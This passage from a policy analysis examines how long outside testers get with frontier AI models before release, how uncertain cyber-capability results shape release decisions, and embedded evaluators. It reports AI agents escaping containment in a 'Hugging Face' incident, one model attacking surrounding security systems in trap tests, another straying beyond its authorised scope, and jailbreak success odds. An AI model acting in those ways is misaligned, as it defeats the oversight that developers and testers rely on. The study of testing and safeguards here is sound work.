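Developers also need time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended about four days before its release. A developer who learns of a dangerous capability that late can still restrict access but has little time to build and test a new safeguard.

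The time between releases is much longer than these testing windows. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.5 after 56 days and Opus 4.6 after another 73. The windows are probably short because developers don't share a model until it is almost finished.

The pace of releases matters more to testers who work with several developers. If three companies each release a major model every nine weeks, a new one arrives every three weeks on average. A team that needs four weeks per model would often have to test two at once.

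### What testers can rule out in the time

The shorter the window, the higher the success rate a tester might miss. Suppose a tester can run ten range attempts at once, each attempt takes 28 hours, and every attempt fails. The table shows the highest success rate that would still be plausible if the tester spent the whole window on these attempts.

| Window | Completed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
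|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20 | 14% |
| 7 days | 60 | 4.9% |
| 14 days | 120 | 2.5% |
| 28 days | 240 | 1.2% |

More computing power would help, since a tester who could run 60 attempts at once would finish 120 in three days. But a billion-token attempt that takes 12 days doesn't fit into a week, however many attempts run in parallel.

### What fills the window

In October 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing. The first is automated testing, which takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are concerning or surprising, AISI adds manual elicitation and some expert probing, which takes another one to two weeks. After a large jump in ability, it may add a third tier of extensive expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people, which can take several weeks.

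AISI called this system its ideal end state. Because the results of one tier trigger the next, a worrying model could need well over a month of testing. With a one-week window, the tester may have to stop just when the automated tests show that more work is needed.

The next table is a rough schedule for ten attempts at a cyber range. The times for elicitation, attempts and reading follow from the estimates in earlier sections. The rest are guesses: a day for set-up, a day to repair a fault and two days for the report.

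| Step | Days | What testers can do before the model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Access, set-up and a check of the sandbox | 1 | Build the sandbox and attack it with an older model |
| Three rounds of trial runs to improve elicitation | 3.5 | Write prompts and scaffolds and try them on an older model |
| Ten full attempts in parallel | 1.2 | Choose the tasks and reserve the computing |
| Transcript reading by four people | 3.1 | Prepare automated scanners and define cheating |
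| Repair of one fault, then ten new attempts | 2.2 | Check the tasks and the scoring |
| Report and review by the developer | 2 | Agree on what the developer may remove |

The whole test takes 13 days, and the original ten attempts account for less than a tenth of that. With only one round of trial runs and no faults to repair, it would still take a little over eight days. Testers who want shorter windows to be useful should therefore focus first on preparing for elicitation and transcript reading, which can save days.

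Developers can also save testers time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. It also provided a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. Without such help, a tester may spend part of a short testing period working out why the agent can't use its tools.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Agreeing on the terms of a review in advance would save time but wouldn't make the tester more independent.

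Testers can't begin some work until they see how a model behaves. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, received a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A cyber tester whose hardest range turns out to be too easy would also need to develop new tests after receiving the model.

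### When the model changes during the test

The model may also improve during testing. AISI's first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower but the newer one could, so a report based only on the first would have been wrong about the newer one.

Getting a model earlier gives testers more time, but the version they test may differ more from the one the developer releases. This matters most when testers find that a model is below a capability threshold, because further training can make that finding outdated within days. A model that is already over the threshold will probably stay over it.

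Testers could examine an early checkpoint thoroughly and repeat part of the test on the final one. The repeat would show if the final checkpoint completed a cyber range that the early one had not, but it could easily miss a rise in success rate, which can take dozens of attempts with each checkpoint to detect.

In 2024, AISI proposed testing models throughout their life. Testers would examine a model during training if it passed the previous best model on general benchmarks. After release, they would test it again if the developer made a significant change, such as adding tools or allowing customers to train the model further. They would also retest it if someone else found a better way to use it, such as a new scaffold. This matters for cyber tests because a better scaffold can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

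The incidents of 2026 gave testers another reason to start early. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI wants to work with companies and other technical bodies on better practices, which could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements, so a developer could still wait until the last week before release to share a model with testers.

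Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents involved escaped much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Both points are convincing for accidents inside a company but weaker for misuse by customers, because customers get the released model and a test of the final checkpoint measures what that model can do.

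OpenAI now evaluates its models and safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Outside cyber testers could follow the same stages by running short automated tests during research and saving long attempts on cyber ranges for a version close to release.

Testing several checkpoints would not cost much in computing. At the prices in AISI's March study, running the 71 CTFs five times on each of four checkpoints would cost about $14,000. But each extra test is another chance for an agent to escape, and unfinished models may behave worse than finished ones.

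### The American order of June 2026

In the United States, a presidential order could give government testers more time than the published windows in the table, if developers agree. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe the process as follows:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which means secret tests of advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
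2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold, in consultation with other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release.
4. After that, the order envisages a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer selects together with the government.

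An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. If testers ran ten range attempts at a time, 90 days would be enough for several hundred attempts and a second round of elicitation. Thirty days would be enough for about 250 attempts, but only if testers spent the whole month running them.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so it gives agencies no power to block a model, whatever they find. Levi and colleagues note that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts. That gives developers a reason to take part, but 30 days is the maximum, and a developer could offer only two days.

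It is also unclear when the benchmarking takes place. The 30 days apply to models that the NSA has already designated as covered, but officials can hardly designate a model without testing it first. If they test it before the 30 days begin, the developer has to share the model even earlier, and if they test it during the 30 days, less time remains for other tests.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that an official had confirmed the voluntary framework was final but gave no details of its contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using it. It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, but without the rules and the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a month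 of testing would be enough to reach a reliable verdict.

The government can influence a release even without formal power to stop it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch on 26 June, and began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI says these partners and expert organisations helped test the safeguards before the general release. A limited preview can add testing time before most customers have access, although some users already have the model.

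### When testers lose access

The length of the testing window matters only if the tester gets access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on voluntary agreements and has no legal power to make a company share a model. They credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so even short windows can be useful.

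In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* adds that Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official. Infosecurity Magazine stated as fact that the administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States.

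One gap in AISI's access is better documented. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that when Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. According to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models, so the announcement doesn't show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, longer than any published AISI testing window in the table. The interruption also overlapped with the end of AISI's own pause after its July incident.

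If the reported request had become permanent, British testers would have had to wait for American agencies to finish. If the American review had taken 30 days and the developer had released the model the next day, AISI would have had no time to test it first. Testing in parallel avoids this, but the developer has to support both teams at once.

The two governments could save time by dividing the tests between them. AISI and CAISI have already tested models together, and CAISI was still one of AISI's partners in October. Each government would then depend more on the other's results. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

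### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially novel systems.

AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which is 15% of those 20 business days. The longest of the recent windows only just reached 20, with METR receiving its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the release. METR's own testing took three weeks.

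Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum time for outside testing. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, and the RAISE Act requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer can therefore meet SB 53's deadline even if outside testers had the model for only a few days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

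Outside testers would depend less on the time they get before a release if they worked inside the company all year. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least once a quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

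In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

Evaluators can have much more time outside a release window. In an earlier project, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic still controlled what outsiders could read, and its redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates.

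OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

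thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these limited projects fall short of OpenAI's pledge of access like an employee's. That seems right for the first phase, in which evaluators receive what each project needs and not the general access of a member of staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

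OpenAI's first agreements also do little for cyber capability tests, because the four organisations will study alignment, monitoring and safeguards. That leaves tests on CTFs and ranges to AISI, CAISI and security companies. These testers could benefit from the same arrangement, because a team inside the company could test its scaffolds on early checkpoints and start long attempts as soon as a suitable version existed.

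### Fixed or flexible windows

A fixed minimum testing period would protect testers' time when a developer wants to release sooner. It would also let testers plan staff and computing in advance. A company that allowed more time for testing wouldn't fall behind rivals bound by the same rule.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum for use inside the company, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact version of the model. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Training could continue, so the rule would not stop work on the next checkpoint, and an auditor could allow a model to be used early in an emergency.

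The same method could work for releases. Because the fingerprint changes when the model changes, anyone could check whether testers had examined the version that customers received. However, a strict rule would restart the testing period after every small correction, including one that made the model safer. annawang therefore considers starting the period from a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one, but someone would have to judge what is similar enough.

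Flexible windows make sense because models need very different amounts of testing. A small update that scores no higher than its predecessor may need only a few days of automated tests, and a four-week wait would delay defenders' access to it for little benefit. A model that solves the hardest range on its first attempt may need more than four weeks, because testers have to build a harder one. Developers might also treat a fixed minimum as the normal length and resist any extension.

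If the developer can shorten the testing window at will, the flexibility mainly benefits the developer. A better rule would set a short minimum for every major model and extend it depending on the results. For example, each model could have ten business days of testing, extended to at least 20 if it improved sharply on quick tests or completed a cyber range that its predecessor had failed. The developer would have to agree to these conditions before testing began, because the planned release may be only days away when the first results arrive.

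## How unfinished tests affect release decisions

Testing can end before testers know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, however long the testing window is. The developer then has to decide on the release without a firm answer. It has five options, and most releases combine several.

| Response | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The developer postpones the release until the tests give an answer | Nobody can use the model in the meantime, and the answer may stay unclear |
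| Assume the threshold is met | The developer applies the stronger safeguards without proof that the model needs them | Some harmless models end up restricted |
| Release to a limited group | Selected users get the model while testing continues | The developer has to choose trustworthy users and keep everyone else out |
| Release with stronger safeguards and keep testing | Most customers get the model with dangerous uses blocked | Attackers may get around the safeguards before testers find the gap |
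| Rely on a safety margin and a forecast | The developer clears a model only if it scores well below the threshold, and prepares safeguards for the model it expects next | Ability may jump further than the forecast |

Delaying a release helps only if more testing would settle the question. A tester who needs 299 failed attempts at a range can get them in about five weeks. If the model has already passed every available test, waiting achieves nothing until someone builds a harder one. AISI took five months to build one such test, Zero Energy.

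### Assuming the worst about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity without proof that it had reached that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill: professional-level CTFs, an internal cyber range and CVE-Bench.

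A model had to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them didn't prove that the model was High. The CTFs follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range has no defenders who might interrupt an attack. Earlier models missed the required score on at least one test, so OpenAI ruled out that they were High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, although it left some range scenarios unsolved. OpenAI couldn't rule out that this model was High, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

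OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent for High, but the margin may have been very small. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about 3 attempts out of 102. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much roughly half the time. If CVE-Bench decided the matter, OpenAI rated the earlier model below High because of a difference too small for the test to measure reliably.

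OpenAI could act quickly because it had expected this. After GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had begun planning as though each new model could reach High, and in the GPT-5.2-Codex system card it predicted that models would cross the threshold soon. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the new level before the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. OpenAI had safeguards ready, including automated monitoring and a trusted-access scheme for advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026).

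### Arguments that a model lacks a skill

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability case, which argues that the model can't do serious harm because it lacks the skill. For cyberattacks it has four premises:

1. A severe attack requires certain skills.
2. The tests measure those skills.
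3. The testers drew out nearly all of the model's ability.
4. The model scored well below what an attack would need.

OpenAI's decisions about the models before GPT-5.3-Codex followed this pattern. An inability case is convenient because it makes safeguards unnecessary. If a model can't write an exploit, it doesn't matter whether a user tricks it into trying. But the argument requires the model to score well below the dangerous level, and each new model scores closer to it.

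Suppose a severe attack would take a human expert 20 hours, and a model tested on a limited token budget has a time horizon of 2 hours. AISI found that a budget 20 times larger raised the horizon of the best models about sevenfold. If the test missed that much, the true horizon would be 14 hours, which is still below 20. But a later model with a measured horizon of 4 hours could have a true horizon of 28 hours, so a measured horizon far below 20 hours would no longer show that the attack is beyond the model. At AISI's estimated rate of progress, that doubling takes about 4.7 months. The argument may fail even sooner, because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need an 80% success rate.

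OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accepts part of this. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and notes that some tests can only help rule a capability out. OpenAI also has to record the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for a release. If the justification is that the model lacks a capability, these conditions should include a better scaffold or a larger token budget.

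Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will hold. This requires different tests, whose results can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, which may stop an attack that the model doesn't refuse. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore has to test all the layers together, against people who keep trying.

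### How much doubt further testing removes

A simple calculation shows what a developer gains by testing for longer. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and m the share of dangerous models that the test misses. Assume that the test never raises a false alarm. If the result is clean, the remaining chance that the model is dangerous is

p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, a clean result from a short test that misses 30% of dangerous models lowers that chance to 7%. A clean result from a longer test that misses only 5% lowers it to about 1.2%.

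| Chance before the test | After a clean short test (misses 30%) | After a clean long test (misses 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 23% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 55% | 17% |

With a 20% prior chance that a model is dangerous, 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The short test catches 140 of them and gives the other 860 models a clean result. If the developer delays those 860 for the longer test, that test catches 50 more dangerous models, or one for about every 17 models delayed. The delay is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards would do more than 17 times as much harm as delaying a release.

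The calculation also shows when longer testing is a poor use of time. For a minor update with a 2% prior chance of being dangerous, the short test already leaves little doubt. For a model that has just beaten its predecessor by a wide margin, the prior chance may be 80%, and even the long test can't lower the estimate below 17%. Assuming that such a model is dangerous without testing it would be wrong only one time in five.

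The prior chance is a judgement, and so is the miss rate, since nobody knows how many dangerous abilities past tests overlooked. More testing lowers the miss rate only if it fixes the reason for the misses. A tester who repeats a test with the same inadequate scaffold will probably miss the same models again. Real tests also raise false alarms. If the long test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, then 80 of the 270 models it flagged would be harmless, and defenders would lose the full use of them with no gain in safety.

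### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's published rules tie testing to releases but set no minimum number of days for it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests before release. So do major new agents, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them, and existing models if a change such as customer fine-tuning makes their earlier assessment outdated. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.

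OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or an outside evaluation. If no automated test reached its set score, the group may clear the model without further work. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework has demanding rules for tests, which should use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available, but it has no rule for what happens if a deep dive is still running on the planned release date.

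If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI's policy is to start work on the safeguards before any formal decision. The company's later governance framework adds that, as a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds in broader terms. In the Frontier Model Forum's list from January 2026, Anthropic's threshold covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". A model reaches Google DeepMind's first cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. According to the Forum, developers often test before they add safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible. Several members also use tiers, so that some measures apply well before the risk becomes unacceptable.

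Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both had rules for doubtful cases. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required the company to treat a model as over a threshold if the company couldn't show otherwise. On that basis, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set an alert score low enough that a model would reach it before the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert score for cyber capabilities in 2025 but not the dangerous level, and the company said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

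Earlier frameworks also set fixed intervals between tests. The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) called for new tests whenever effective computing, the amount of computing used in training adjusted for better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months, and Anthropic extended the three months to six in 2024. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training.

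Testing at fixed intervals limits how much a model can change between two tests, so a developer can choose a safety margin that covers that change. This works less well when ability grows without much extra computing. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often. It responded with automated tests that could keep up, supported by occasional in-depth assessments.

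### What delayed GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. Some reports presented this uncertainty as a definite finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, for example, opened by saying that OpenAI had assessed the model's cyber capabilities as "critical".

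The firm verdict came 25 days later, on 1 September. By then, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI put together a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

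OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the verdict, but it had started strengthening its safeguards earlier. On the day it announced its doubts in August, it extended live monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and expanded its tests of the safeguards. Doubt was enough reason for OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards, but a firm negative verdict would still have been useful, because the company could then have relaxed some restrictions.

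OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the delays to the Hugging Face incident and to the work of securing, monitoring and aligning its models, so slow capability testing doesn't seem to have caused them. The company paused one type of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

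The later delays also had other causes. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September followed a containment failure. Reuters reported that month that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. In that case the tests had produced a bad result.

Faster capability tests would therefore have saved little time in August. An earlier warning might have saved several weeks, because OpenAI could have started on the safeguards in June if quick tests on a checkpoint had raised the same doubt then. But the security work after the Hugging Face incident would still have taken time, and some of it overlapped with the work on the safeguards.

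Astra also showed that the rules were incomplete. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether it followed its rule depends on whether the controls it introduced that month count as the missing standard. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that the safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework, which it had already said it would revise.

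### Testing after the release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Most customers received it with stronger safeguards while testing continued. After the launch, on 22 September, OpenAI added the model's results on updated alignment tests to Astra's system card, according to the card's change notes (OpenAI, 2026).

Before Astra's release, OpenAI tested its models with traps based on the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But Astra soon behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in an outside test, AISI's September simulations of supply-chain attacks. The two organisations tested different situations, and their results together show that a model can behave well in tests modelled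 on the last incident and still misbehave in another way.

A developer that tests after release needs to be able to act on what it finds. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten a classifier or remove access within hours. But it can't undo an attack, so these measures work better against risks that build up slowly than against a single severe attack.

### Limiting who gets the model

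Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits had left little doubt about its ability, but Anthropic still limited the model's release so that selected partners could find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became widely available. Testing also continued on a newer checkpoint.

OpenAI divided access to Astra more finely by limiting what each customer could do with it. At launch, OpenAI let the general version help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt long tasks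 unrelated to cybersecurity. A customer using the chatbot could review the interrupted action, but in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected customers. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high-severity, and working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Defenders probably wanted such a tool as soon as possible, but attackers would have wanted it just as much.

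### The case for and against waiting

Delaying a model's release may shorten the head start that defenders have over attackers. Haigh of the NCSC estimated that open-weight models lag by four to six months. If that is right, and a developer holds a model back from everyone for one month, defenders have three to five months to use it before attackers have something similar. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman similarly argued that deploying models quickly helps to secure software before even more powerful ones arrive.

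Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, went further in Infosecurity Magazine, arguing that open-weight models already had similar capabilities to Astra, so restricting it only hindered legitimate customers. Haigh's estimate and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that he overstated the similarity. But Mo is right that a restriction loses much of its value once attackers can download an equivalent model.

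Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The new clause avoids delaying a release when the delay would protect nobody, but it also means that the least careful developer can affect everyone else's standards.

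The strongest reason to wait for a test to finish before releasing a model is that some releases are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if a test later finds a dangerous skill. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has much more reason to finish the long test than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

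Restricted access can fail as well. If 50 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance per year of an employee or intruder misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse within a year is about 39%. The developer can limit the damage by closing a misused account, but it can't recover stolen weights. OpenAI reported in November that some groups were trying to distil its models, which means training another model on the original's answers. Limiting the number of users slows distillation and makes it easier to notice.

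A developer can partly reconcile these arguments by delaying the general release while giving defenders early access, which lengthens their head start. But this leaves out small organisations that no developer has selected, which often have the weakest security, and it leaves the choice to companies that profit from the release. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, objected that AI developers had warned of the need for safeguards more than a year before they slowed down, and he called for outside oversight.

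### When precaution replaces a precise test

A developer doesn't need a precise verdict if it would apply the same safeguards either way. If it already has monitoring, classifiers and a trusted-access scheme for High models, treating one more model as High adds some friction for customers and has few other drawbacks. A few days of quick tests are enough to show that the developer can't rule out that level.

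This works for only one threshold at a time. In February, OpenAI stopped having to prove that its models were High, but by August it had the same uncertainty about Critical. A developer with safeguards for High also doesn't know whether they are strong enough for the next level, so it still needs hard cyber ranges and expert testing to find out how far above the first threshold a model is.

At the highest level, precaution mostly becomes a question of who should get access. The Preparedness Framework lists trust as one possible basis for a release, meaning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. To support that claim, a developer needs evidence about its customers, their security and their reasons for wanting the model, which cyber ranges don't provide. Capability tests can still show which functions are dangerous enough to restrict, so that a developer can block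 exploit writing without also taking code review away from a hospital's security team.

Precaution is least useful for models with open weights, because the developer can't restrict access after release. To justify releasing the weights, the developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill, even after others have removed its safeguards and trained it further. This argument, called an inability case, is the only one available, and it requires the slowest kind of testing. A developer that can't make this case has to keep the weights private.
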